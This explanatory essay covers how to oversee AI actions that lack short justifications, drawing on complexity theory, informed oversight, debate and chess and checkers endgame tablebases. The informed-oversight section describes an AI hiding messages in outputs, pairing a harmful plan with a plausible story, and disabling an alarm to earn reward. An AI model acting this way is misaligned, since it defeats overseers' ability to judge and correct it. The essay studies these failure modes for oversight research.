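# Overseeing correct AI actions that have no short explanation

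## What it means for a correct action to have no short justification

Overseeing an AI system means deciding whether to accept the actions it proposes. The overseer, a person or a weaker system, usually relies on an explanation, meaning an argument short and familiar enough for a person to follow and judge. Some correct actions have no such explanation because a computer found them by exhaustive search. This kind of search covers every possibility, either by checking it directly or by ruling out a whole group at once. The only reason anyone can give for the action is that the search found nothing better. Perfect play in chess endings is often like this, and so are many optimal delivery routes and work schedules.

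An overseer who rejects every action that lacks a short justification loses the good ones, but accepting them all leaves no defence against a mistaken or deceptive system. Computer scientists and mathematicians faced versions of this problem long before modern AI. Their methods rest on the observation that checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it, though how much less depends on the kind of claim.

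### A forced win in a small game

Suppose a two-player game lasts eight turns, four for each player, with ten legal moves at every turn. There are 10⁸ (100 million) possible sequences of eight moves, called lines. A program searches all of them and prints its result: the first player can force a win by opening with move 7.

A proof of this result needs only 10⁴ of the 10⁸ lines. It has to cover every reply the loser could make, because a single good reply would spoil the win, but it needs only one good move at each of the winner's turns. The winner's plan can be written as a table with one entry for each position in which the winner has to move, which takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 entries. Such a table is a certificate, data that comes with an answer and lets a simple program, the checker, confirm the answer without repeating the search. The checker plays the table against every sequence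 of replies and accepts if all 10⁴ lines end in a win.

At ten seconds a line, a person could check the proof by hand in about 28 hours, while the full search would take almost 32 years. In any game of this shape, the number of lines in the proof is the square root of the number in the search, but this makes checking practical only for short games. With 40 turns instead of eight, the search has 10⁴⁰ lines and the proof has 10²⁰. A machine that checked a billion lines a second would need more than 3,000 years for the proof alone.

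The action is a single digit, but the table supporting it has 1,111 entries. A person who worked through all of them would know that move 7 wins, but not why. Sampling does not help much either. If only one of the 10,000 lines refutes the plan, an overseer who checks 100 lines at random will miss it 99 times out of 100.

### Good enough and best

A filled-in Sudoku is easy to check, however long it took to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs.

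Now suppose the answer is that no such group exists. Then there is no list to check. The claim covers every possible group, so the obvious way to confirm it is to repeat the search.

To confirm that an action is optimal, an overseer has to check both kinds of claim. Confirming that a delivery route through 20 cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres only requires adding up 20 distances, but confirming that no shorter route exists requires ruling out about 6 × 10¹⁶ alternatives. If a "good enough" action is acceptable, the overseer can fix a threshold in advance and check only that the action meets it, which is often sensible in practice.

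Settling for a good-enough standard can shorten the justification when the standard concerns only the action itself, such as its length, cost or weight, but not when the standard must hold in every possible case. "This move wins" is a good-enough standard, since it does not require the quickest or prettiest win, but checking it took 10,000 lines because a winning move must win against every reply. Requirements such as "no intruder can get in" or "the aircraft never collide" have the same form.

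A claim that something does not exist can have a short proof, even when there are many possibilities to rule out. For example, dominoes cannot exactly cover the 62 squares of a chessboard that is missing two opposite corners. The number of arrangements to try is enormous, but each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, so the remaining squares are not split evenly between black and white. Nobody has a general method for finding such short proofs, or for knowing when none exists.

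### How complexity theory sorts these claims

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, n. Polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, counts as efficient, while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, does not. The class P holds the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP holds the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, as with the Facebook group and the route under 1,000 kilometres. In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this the shortest route?" belongs to coNP because one shorter route proves that the answer is "no", but no one knows of a comparable certificate that works in general for a "yes". Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that if NP and coNP are different classes, no proof system has short proofs for all true claims that nothing of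 a given kind exists.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes games with a modest number of turns. A program that searches the eight-turn game has a hundred million lines of play to check, but it needs to store only the eight moves of the line it is on. EXPTIME is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time. P is contained in both NP and coNP, those two are contained in PSPACE, and PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME. Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so at least one step from P up to EXPTIME must add problems, but they have not been able to prove which.

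Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein placed chess in this hierarchy in 1981. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so they let the board grow to n × n squares, with more pieces to match, and asked whether White can force a win from a given position. This problem is as hard as any in EXPTIME. No efficient method can solve it, and this result does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Forced wins on large boards can take exponentially many moves, so remembering one line of play at a time no longer works. If the rules cap the length of a game at a polynomial number of moves, the problem is again in PSPACE.

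The theorem concerns boards that grow without limit, so it has no bearing on the standard 8 × 8 game. It also concerns solving time, not certificates. Hardly any theorist believes that NP equals EXPTIME, but nobody has ruled it out, and if they are equal, every won position has a short certificate.

### Where the conjectures stand

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he believes the classes differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He seems much less sure that a proof is far off, since he wrote a day later that he felt one "is not far" (quoted in Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). NP ≠ coNP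 is also unproved, because a proof of it would also prove P ≠ NP.

In late October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic followed with a paper of its own. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999 as a stronger form of P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions that each mention three of them. The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, so the exponent grows in proportion to n. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm takes time 2 to a power of order n · log log n / √(log n), apart from a polynomial factor, and this power grows slightly more slowly than n.

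Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the algorithm that attains the main bound remains an exhaustive search until the input reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far beyond the memory of any computer. The result also doesn't carry over to everything in NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route, where the best algorithms still need roughly 2ⁿ steps. Many estimates of the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis, and they have now lost their support, though that doesn't make them false.

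Searching is therefore as hard for an overseer as it was before, but the argument that a search *must* be hard because the hypothesis requires it no longer has the same standing.

A proof that P = NP would matter more, though it would settle less than people tend to assume. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls that it would in theory let a computer efficiently find the proof of any theorem, provided the formal proof is not too long. (A formal proof is written in a logical language that lets a machine check every step.) NP and coNP would then coincide, and the claim that no shorter route exists would always have a short certificate. But if P = NP and P differs from EXPTIME, winning positions in chess on growing boards cannot all have short certificates, so some correct moves would still have only long proofs.

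### Short to write down, long to run

The justification for an action of this kind can be compressible in the literal sense, although people sometimes describe it as incompressible. A tablebase, for example, gives the exact result of every position in a class of game endings. The table may be huge, but the program that generates it is short, because it needs only the rules of the game and a procedure for working backwards from the final positions.

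The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. By this measure a tablebase is simple. A sequence of coin tosses is complex, because the shortest program for it will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence and do little more than quote it. Yet nobody thinks coin tosses contain hidden reasoning. Logical depth, a measure Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, distinguishes the two by running time. In its simplest form, the depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is no more than s symbols longer than the shortest one, where s is a small allowance. Coin tosses and a string of a million zeros are both shallow, because short enough programs can print them quickly. A tablebase appears to be deep, because the short programs that print it take a very long time to run.

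Both measures apply to an action's justification, which has a length and takes work to check. They don't apply directly to the action itself, since "play move 7" is short and quick to print. The following comparison uses the eight-turn game.

| Justification for "move 7 wins" | Length | Work for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The search program, with an instruction to run it | A page of code | 10⁸ lines |
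| The table of winning moves | 1,111 entries | 10⁴ lines |
| A general rule for the game, if it has one | A few sentences and a short proof | Minutes |

For an overseer's purposes, an action lacks a short justification when nothing like the last row is available. Each of the other rows makes a small demand in one column and a large one in the other, and both are infeasible in a game of 40 turns. Length also depends on the proof language, since some languages shorten certain arguments enormously.

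It is usually impossible to establish whether the last row is truly empty or merely empty so far. A short rule may exist even where exhaustive search seems necessary, as in large positions in the game of Nim. Players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. In 1901 Charles Bouton published a rule that makes the search unnecessary. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, adds the columns without carrying, and always leaves the opponent a total of zero.

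To confirm by brute force that an action has no short explanation, someone would have to read every possible text up to some length, and there are about 10¹⁴³¹ strings of 1,000 letters and spaces. Formal proof is limited too. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for any given consistent system of axioms, there is a number N such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds N. Considering only fast programs gets around Chaitin's theorem, but there are still too many texts to read.

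Complexity theory cannot show that a single move is hard, because its theorems describe how difficulty grows across infinite families of problems. For one fixed position, the program that prints "7" is correct and finishes at once. Even for families, proofs that no shortcut exists are rare. The determinant and the permanent of an n × n table of numbers are both sums of n! products, and they differ only in that the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The determinant has a well-known shortcut. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has none, and the proof came nearly half a century later, on 23 November 2026, from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof covers only computations built from additions and multiplications, and shows that computing the permanent this way takes more than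 any polynomial number of steps.

Short explanations also often turn up late. Within days of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof written for simplicity. On Computational Complexity, Fortnow advises readers who want to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. So in most hard cases, we can say only that nobody has a short explanation so far and the system has not produced one. An overseer who has to decide today faces the same practical difficulty as if no short explanation existed.

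### Informed oversight

AI safety researchers encountered this difficulty when they asked how to train a system through rewards. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls it the informed oversight problem. In the formal version in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a system A produces an action y, and an overseer B gives it a score, B(y). Training pushes A towards high scores, but the overseer cares about U(y), the true value of the action. The scheme works if A cannot foresee where the score and the true value differ. It can fail even when B is more intelligent than A, because A may have had thoughts while choosing y that never occurred to B.

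One example is a Sudoku with many solutions. A solves it and gives B only part of the grid. B can solve the puzzle too, but will probably reach a different solution, so B cannot tell whether A's part belongs to any complete solution. In another example, A must draw pictures of cats that contain no hidden message, and B cannot detect such messages. Two more examples use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. B wants strings that the function produces from some input beginning with 111 in one example, and strings that it does not produce from any short input beginning with 111 in the other. In both, B cannot tell whether a string qualifies by looking at it.

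Christiano's comment on the Arbital page divides these examples in a way that closely matches NP and coNP. The system can justify the Sudoku fragment by revealing the full grid, and it can justify a string of the wanted form by revealing the input. There is no short proof that a picture is free of hidden messages, but if it does contain one, the message itself is a short proof that the picture is bad. The same goes for the string that must *not* come from a short input of the given form. In these last two cases, asking the system to justify itself doesn't help, and the overseer needs a source of arguments against the action. Christiano leaves open how to elicit those arguments, and adds that realistic cases will have plenty of arguments on both sides.

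Letting B inspect A's thought processes would help in principle, but B would need to understand something about how A thinks, which may be as hard as the original problem.

Rejecting every action the overseer does not understand is a simple rule that would block many bad actions, but Christiano objects that it limits the system to the overseer's own ability. Suppose an action X reliably has good results, but the reasons are very hard to discover. Under the rule, the system never takes X, and a developer who drops the rule ends up with a more capable product. Strengthening the overseer, for example with AI assistants, may eventually allow it to understand X, but by then a stronger system will have found some action Y whose reasons are even harder to discover.

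The rule is also hard to apply because every real action has some consequences that the overseer foresees and others that it does not, so "understood" is a matter of degree. If the overseer demands reasons along with the action, a strong enough system could search for a harmful plan and a plausible story together. Relying on past results has a similar weakness, which Christiano illustrates with a system that guards a computer network. If the overseer rewards the system whenever no attack is visible, disabling the alarm earns the same reward as stopping the attacker.

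Someone who reasons their way to a plan generally knows why it should work. An overseer lacks that knowledge when a powerful search has picked the plan out of millions, even if the overseer ran the search. This weakens one possible defense of the rule, which is that people act on their own ideas without foreseeing every consequence, so an overseer could hold the system to the same standard.

How much harm the rule does depends on what happens after a refusal. An overseer can reject an unexplained change to a working network and keep the network as it is. But in the eight-turn game, the player has to move. If move 7 is the only winning move, refusing it means choosing one of nine losing moves, and the player has no explanation for those either. Rejection is therefore a reasonable default when doing nothing is safe, but a poor one when every option carries a risk that nobody has examined.

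### What an overseer can check

When an explanation is available, the overseer can judge it directly, as with Bouton's rule for Nim. This takes little effort, and the overseer can then handle the next position alone. This method fails when the explanation is persuasive but false.

With a certificate or a formal proof, the overseer needs to understand less. The checker goes through the 10,000 lines, so it no longer matters whether the search was honest or competent. The overseer still relies on the checker, the hardware it runs on, and the specification, which is the precise statement of what the action is supposed to satisfy. These make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an accepted answer to be right. If the specification misstates the rules of a game, even a flawless check will only confirm a win under the wrong rules, so a person still has to read the specification.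 OpenAI's refutation came with a formal proof, and Szeider compared the statement the machine had checked with the result OpenAI had announced. The two agreed, except that the formal version has a somewhat weaker bound.

Where no certificate exists, or where it is too large to store, the overseer can examine the search program that found the action. The overseer can read the code, test it on small games with known answers, and perhaps have someone else write a second program and compare the results. Each full repetition requires searching another 10⁸ lines, and a mistake that both programs share will go unnoticed.

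The overseer can also ask questions, which in the eight-turn game means playing the loser's side while the system plays the winner's. Each line takes only eight moves to play, but if just one of the 10,000 lines refutes the plan, an overseer who replies at random has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. The idea behind debate is to have a second strong system choose the replies, because a system that knows the refutation can demonstrate it in four moves. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai et al., 2026) notes that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE for an overseer with very little computing power, provided that one of the two systems is truthful.

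## Chess endgame tables: perfect moves and how they are checked

In the eight-turn game, a table of 1,111 entries was enough to prove a win. Chess has had similar tables since the 1970s, though they are now vastly larger. These tables, called tablebases, cover endgames, when few pieces remain. They record the result of each position and usually how far away the win is. A player who looks up every move plays perfectly without needing to know why the moves are right.

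Programs build these tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from positions where the game is over and works backwards. The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed the method for chess and checkers in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein used a computer to solve several three- and four-piece endings for his 1970 doctoral thesis.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Chess players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row. With the white king on c5, the white queen on h7, the black king on c8 and White to move, White can force checkmate in two moves. A retrograde program finds this as follows.

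1. The program lists every checkmate, meaning every position where the king of the player to move is under attack and that player has no legal move. In two of them the white king is on c6. One has the white queen on b7 and the black king on b8, and the other has the queen on d7 and the king on d8. The program marks both "lost in 0".
2. It takes back White's last move. The queen could have come from h7 in both cases. So with the white king on c6, the queen on h7 and the black king on b8 or d8, White to move is "won in 1".
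3. It takes back a move by Black, whose king could have come from c8. Black chooses here, so the program has to look at every legal move from c8. There are only two, to b8 and d8, because White's pieces attack the other squares. Both lead to wins for White, so Black is "lost in 2".
4. It takes back White's king move from c5 to c6 and reaches the original position, which is "won in 3".

The numbers count plies, which are single moves by either player, so "won in 3" is a mate in two. The program repeats these steps until no new wins or losses can appear. Any position still unmarked is a draw, because neither player can force checkmate from it.

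A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen, so the tables with fewer pawns must also come first.

The method handles a win in 500 moves the same way as a win in two, but the number of positions limits it. The table below gives file sizes for Syzygy, a compact format by Ronald de Man that records the result and the distance to the next capture or pawn move.

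| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions | Size in Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 kilobytes |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 megabytes |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 980 megabytes |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 38,200 trillion | about 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

Tables that record the distance to checkmate take more space. A Moscow team computed such tables for seven pieces in 2012 on the Lomonosov supercomputer, and they fill about 140 terabytes.

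### Wins that nobody understands

The longest wins in these tables take hundreds of moves, but the records use two different measures. Depth to mate counts the winner's moves until checkmate. Depth to conversion counts only those until the first capture or promotion that leads to a simpler won ending.

The six-piece record is 262 moves to mate. Ken Thompson, who built many of the early tables at Bell Laboratories, and Peter Karrer found it in 2000, in the ending of king, rook and knight against king and two knights. ChessBase (2022) lists the later records. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece win that takes 517 moves to conversion, with queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight. The Lomonosov tables then produced a mate in 549. In that win, White starts with a queen and a pawn, promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, and reaches the same ending as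 the 517-move record. Bourzutschky prefers to count moves to conversion because an opening stretch of captures or promotions can inflate a count to mate. He later solved all the eight-piece endings without pawns. The longest win took 584 moves to conversion, though some people had expected wins of more than 1,000 moves.

The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé, who collects chess records, wrote of the 262-move win that a grandmaster understands its moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. He later looked at the positions after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 moves of the 549-move win. All five seemed to him equally far from a win, and Black seemed, if anything, to have more freedom after 400 moves than after 200.

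The newest tables cover part of the eight-piece endings. Lichess' *Op1*, the February 2026 announcement from the free chess site that hosts them, describes a collaboration between Bourzutschky and the programmer Niklas Fiekas. The tables include positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can promote unless something is captured first. Two pawns can stand on the board in 2,256 ways, and only 120 of these form such a pair. A move that captures nothing leaves the pair in place, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved, so the program never needs the rest of the eight-piece tables. (It leaves out lopsided endings in which one side has only a king and a pawn.)

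The resulting tables cover about 500 trillion positions and take up roughly 69 terabytes. They include 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in games.

The new tables have already overturned judgements about old games. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* looked up endings from Irish players' games, including one between Louis Roos and Anthony McCarthy in 1980. Roos was two pawns ahead, but the position was a draw. At move 43 McCarthy had three moves that kept the draw but played a different one. Roos then missed the only winning move.

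### A check that looks one move ahead

An overseer who doubts a table could run the same program again, but that would repeat any mistake in the program. The alternative is to compare each entry with the entries one legal move away. Every entry describes the position from the point of view of the player to move, and it must satisfy one of these rules:

- "Lost in 0" appears at every checkmate and nowhere else.
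- At "won in n", at least one move leads to "lost in n − 1", and no move leads to a loss with a smaller number.
- At "lost in n", with n above zero, the player has at least one legal move, every move leads to a "won" entry, and the largest number among those entries is n − 1.
- At "drawn", either the position is stalemate, meaning the player has no legal move but is not in check, or at least one move leads to "drawn" and none leads to "lost".

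If every entry obeys these rules, the whole table is correct, whatever program produced it. For wins and losses, the proof is by induction on n. "Lost in 0" is correct because the position is checkmate. Suppose that every win and loss with a number below n is correct. A player at "won in n" can move to "lost in n − 1", which is a real loss for the opponent, so the win is real. A player at "lost in n" can only move to "won" entries with smaller numbers, which are real wins for the opponent, so the loss is real.

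The distances are also exact. From a position marked "won in n", the winner cannot move to a lost position numbered below n − 1, and from one marked "lost in n", the loser always has a move that lowers the number by only one. So the winner can force mate in n plies but no faster.

Draws need a different argument, because a drawn game could go on forever and there is no number of moves to count down. Unless the game has ended in stalemate, a player at a "drawn" entry can move to another "drawn" entry. The opponent then has no move to a "lost" entry, so the player's next entry is either "drawn" or "won". A player who keeps choosing this way never reaches a "lost" entry and cannot be checkmated. The opponent can do the same, so neither player can force a win.

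The proof assumes that the smaller tables have passed the same check. It also makes the important assumption that the checker identifies legal moves correctly.

This is a certificate in the sense of the eight-turn game, but a very long one. A win in 262 moves has more than 10⁷⁸ lines if the loser has just two replies at each turn. The table makes checking possible because different lines often reach the same positions, and the checker visits each position only once. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* takes its title from the number of White-to-move positions in that ending. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 5,600 years. A computer that checked ten million entries a second would need half an hour, or about 16 months for all the seven-piece tables.

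Checking an endgame table does not save much time over building it. Bourzutschky and Konoval spent 17½ days generating one seven-piece ending in 2005 and another five days verifying it. The main benefit of checking is that the overseer no longer has to rely on the program that generated the table.

### Why the distances matter

If a table records only "won", "lost" and "drawn", its entries can be wrong and still be consistent with the rules. Suppose positions A and B are both drawn, A has a move to B, and B's only move leads back to A. If the table wrongly marks A as won and B as lost, both entries follow the rules, because A has a move to a lost position and B's only move leads to a won one. This cannot happen if the table also records distances, because A's distance would have to be larger than B's and B's larger than A's.

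If a table without distances passes the check, the same induction from the checkmates still shows that every real win and loss is labeled correctly, so only drawn positions can have false labels.

This weakness affects the largest tables for checkers (draughts). *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes the tables behind Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta. The team wanted the largest tables that would fit on its disks, so it stored no distances. Checking every position against its neighbours, including those in smaller tables, took about 40% of the running time, more than any other stage.

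In October 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice computed the checkers tables for up to eight pieces independently. The Chinook team compared the results with its own tables and found a few thousand wrong entries in its seven-piece tables, which had passed every test. Schaeffer and colleagues do not give the cause, so it is unclear whether it was a loop of the kind just described. They conclude that the best check is for someone else to compute the tables again and compare the results.

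### Checking one line, or a sample

Checking only the moves that the players make can miss a false entry in the table. In the mate in two, suppose White moves the king to c6, Black replies with the king to b8, and White gives mate on b7. The entries along the way are 3, 2, 1 and 0, as they should be. But this line does not test Black's other reply, moving the king to d8. If that move led to a draw, the entry "lost in 2" would be false, even though the game ended in checkmate.

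A false table can contain a perfect countdown along a line of any length, provided the loser follows the table's recommendations. To check even one claim of a forced win, the overseer has to cover every reply the loser could make at every turn.

Random spot checks have a different problem. If a fraction p of the entries break a rule, an overseer who checks k entries at random misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, or roughly e^(−pk). The results for a table of 17,823,400,766 entries are:

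| Entries that break a rule | Chance that a million random checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.994% |
| 1,000 | 94.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% |

If the table has 1,000 such entries, the overseer needs about 53 million checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If it has only one, the overseer needs to check 95% of the table for the same chance.

A table can contain far more errors than rule violations. In one realistic case, a program wrongly marks a single drawn position as checkmate and makes no other mistake. When it works backwards from that position, it may wrongly mark thousands of others as won or lost. These entries agree with their neighbours, so the false checkmate is the only entry that breaks a rule.

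If three million random checks find no violations, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than one entry in a million breaks a rule. This table could still contain up to about 17,800 violations, and the wrong entries that result from them could include the one for the position on the board.

### What went wrong in practice

The proof that the check works does not show that it was programmed correctly. Hurd and Haworth collected the known errors in game tables in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, from errors in the design of the programs to errors in the use of the finished files.

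For years the most widely used chess tables came from Eugene Nalimov, who ran a separate check on each one after generating it. The check rejected some faulty tables. But it shared 80% of its code with the generator, so Hurd and Haworth call it separate but not independent. If both programs use the same faulty routine to list the legal moves, the check will confirm a table built on the wrong rules. When Hurd and Haworth wrote, nobody had found an error in Nalimov's published tables.

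Other errors came from cases that a programmer had overlooked. The generator FEG at first failed to record the checkmates in endings where the longest forced mate takes one move. One such ending is king and two knights against king (KNNK), where White usually cannot force a win but a few checkmates exist. The "KNNK bug" affected seven four-piece tables and 35 five-piece tables, because the results in larger tables depend on those in smaller ones. It then spread to many of Bourzutschky's six-piece tables before he noticed it.

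Ignoring underpromotion also caused errors. A pawn that reaches the last row nearly always becomes a queen, but occasionally a rook, bishop or knight is the only right choice. Thompson warned that one of his early tables was correct only if nobody underpromoted, and Lewis Stiller later found an "error" in it that came from this restriction.

Allowing pawns to promote to any piece greatly increases the number of endings that must be solved. In Lichess's example, rook and three pawns against rook and one pawn, a full solution requires solving 175 eight-piece endings, compared with eight if pawns may only become queens. The queen-only table would be right in most positions, and it would pass a local check that also allowed only queen promotions.

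The comparison of the two checkers computations is the clearest success for independent repetition, although accounts of it differ. Hurd and Haworth write that it found errors on both sides, while Schaeffer and colleagues mention errors only in the Chinook tables. In both accounts, the two programs, written by different people, had not made the same mistakes. The Chinook team later offered to compare its nine-piece results with another group's, but that group declined.

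The Chinook team also had a faulty processor, bad memory and a disk crash during the 18 months it spent computing the nine-piece tables and part of the ten-piece ones. At least once a month, a file arrived damaged after being copied over the network. The team added a checksum, a short number computed from the data, to every 1,024-byte block so that the program would detect any change. Even so, parts of the tables occasionally failed verification when the logs showed no error.

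Software can also misread or misinterpret a correct table. Some of Nalimov's tables use one byte for each position and others use two, and software set for the wrong size reads wrong values from an undamaged file. At the 2002 World Computer-Checkers Championship, the program Kingsrow lost a drawn game, and its chance of the title, because of a fault in reading its table files. If a chess program takes distances to the next capture or pawn move for distances to mate, it may pass up a winning capture of an undefended piece, because the capture starts a new count that can be higher than the old one.

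Hurd and Haworth recommend that every file state its own measure, format and rules, and carry a signature that reveals any damage. The local check covers none of these ordinary precautions, because it tests a table's contents and not how anyone reads them.

### The solution of checkers

The Chinook team used its tables to solve checkers from the opening position. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game is a draw with best play. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the program traced the last branches on 27 April 2007, ending an 18-year project.

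Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many for a complete table. Researchers worked backwards to solve all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. A separate program then searched forwards from the start of the game until its lines of play reached positions in the tables. Captures are compulsory, so the number of pieces falls quickly.

The forward search did not have to cover every position, because proving a draw requires only one strategy for each player that guarantees at least a draw. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. The team showed that White cannot win with any of its seven replies to one of these moves, 9–13, so Black can at least draw. To show that Black cannot do better, the program needed only one White reply to each first move, provided that reply prevented a Black win. The team chose these replies to keep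 the work small, and the whole proof required 19 opening sequences of three single moves each.

A central program kept track of the proof and sent positions to other computers, which tried to settle each one. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions. The team stored only the top of the proof, about ten million positions, because saving every line down to the tables would have taken many tens of terabytes. When someone follows a line to the end of the stored part, the program searches again from there, which takes about two minutes.

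The published proof is therefore only partly a certificate. An overseer can check that the ten million stored positions are consistent with one another, but must rely on the search program and the tables for everything below them. Repeating all the missing searches at two minutes each would take about 38 years on one computer, or nine months on 50, the average number the project used in its last year.

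*Checkers Is Solved* argues that an error in the computation would probably not change the result. To do so, an error 40 plies from the start would have to change the value of every position on the path back to the start, and at most of those positions a wrong value from further down makes no difference. This is reasonable for isolated accidents such as a damaged file, but a programming mistake could produce the same error in many branches at once. The team knew of one such danger and developed a new algorithm to avoid it. Repeating a position can lead to a draw, so a position's value may depend on the moves that led to it, and standard search methods can then record false draws. The team also compared its main lines with human analysis and found mistakes only in the human analysis.

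### Tables proved from the laws of chess

Repeating the computation independently makes a shared mistake less likely but cannot rule it out. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005), Hurd instead produced tables with a formal proof that they follow from the laws of chess.

Hurd began by writing the laws of chess in a logical language. For example, a rook attacks every other square in its row or column, as long as no piece stands in between. About 60 such definitions cover the game without pawns or castling. They have to include facts that players take for granted, such as that every piece is on the board. Without that rule, the definitions would describe chess on an infinite board.

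The last definitions define winning through the same backward steps as retrograde analysis. Black has lost within 0 moves if Black is checkmated. White, to move, can win if some move leads to a position that Black has lost within n moves. Black has lost within n + 1 moves if Black has already lost within n, or if Black has at least one legal move and every legal move lets White reach a position that Black has lost within n.

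Hurd verified the construction of the tables one step at a time. If the set of all positions lost within n moves is right, a single theorem shows that the set for n + 1 is right too. One theorem can cover millions of positions, and no ending in these tables needs more than about 40 steps. Proving each entry separately would have taken hundreds of millions of proofs. Another option was to prove that a program for generating tables is correct. Hurd and Haworth consider this the most promising route to larger tables, though it takes too much labour for anything less than critical infrastructure.

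Hurd used decision diagrams to represent large sets of positions compactly. The square of a piece can be written with six binary digits, three for the column and three for the row, so four pieces take 24. A decision diagram is a network of questions (nodes) about these digits, and each path through it ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Paths that continue in the same way can share the rest of the network, so the diagram can be much smaller than a list of the positions. Hurd's tables needed about six nodes for every 100 winning positions.

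HOL4, a program that checks proofs in this logic, built the tables together with software for decision diagrams. The two programs solved every ending of up to four pieces without pawns in a little over five hours on an ordinary computer of the time. The tables cover about 800 million legal positions, counting a position separately for each side to move. HOL4 performed about 83 million basic steps of logic, roughly one for every ten positions, and the diagram software did the rest.

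The proof also revealed a possible source of error in the usual rule, which is to stop when a step adds no new winning positions. With king, queen and rook against king, White needs at most six moves to force mate, and the set of winning positions stops growing after six steps. An ordinary program might stop there. But Black can sometimes capture the queen, and mate with king and rook against king can take 16 moves, so new wins could in principle still appear after several steps that add none. Hurd had to continue to 16 steps to prove the result in HOL4, though he found no new wins.

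An overseer who accepts these tables has to trust the 60 definitions, the core of HOL4, the diagram software and the hardware. Hurd and Haworth say the core of such a system is typically a few hundred lines of code. The definitions need careful reading because a proof checker would not detect a wrong rule that was stated consistently. In the appendix to Hurd's paper, the definition of a move lacks a pair of brackets, and by the usual conventions it would exempt captures from the rule against leaving one's own king in check. This is probably a printing error, since the results agree with Nalimov's.

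The method stopped at four pieces because decision diagrams do not compress larger sets of positions well enough. The ordinary tables had reached five pieces by then and now go up to seven, so the strongest kind of check covers only a tiny part of the tables players use.

### Right for slightly different rules

Even a flawless table may describe a game slightly different from chess. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. *The longest possible chess game* describes a further rule from 2014 that ends the game automatically after 75 such moves. The 584-move win involves no capture until the end, so in a real tournament a defender who knows the fifty-move rule could claim a draw.

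The rule also means the position on the board alone no longer determines the result. Suppose 99 plies have passed since the last capture or pawn move, and a player faces mate on the opponent's next move. One more quiet move brings the count to 100, and the player can claim a draw. The same position would be lost if the count were at zero.

An exact table for tournament chess would need up to 100 entries for each position, one for each value of the fifty-move count. The same local check would work on these entries but could take up to 100 times as much computation. The Syzygy tables use a method that needs less computation, adding two results to the usual win, draw and loss to mark wins and losses that the fifty-move rule turns into draws. But many of the best-known records, including the 262-move win, were calculated without the rule.

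The tables also leave out castling, a move of the king and a rook together that is legal only if neither has moved. Lichess estimates that castling is possible in less than 0.2% of all eight-piece positions. The omission hardly matters in practice, because Hurd and Haworth report that the right to castle has never lasted until move 49 in known games.

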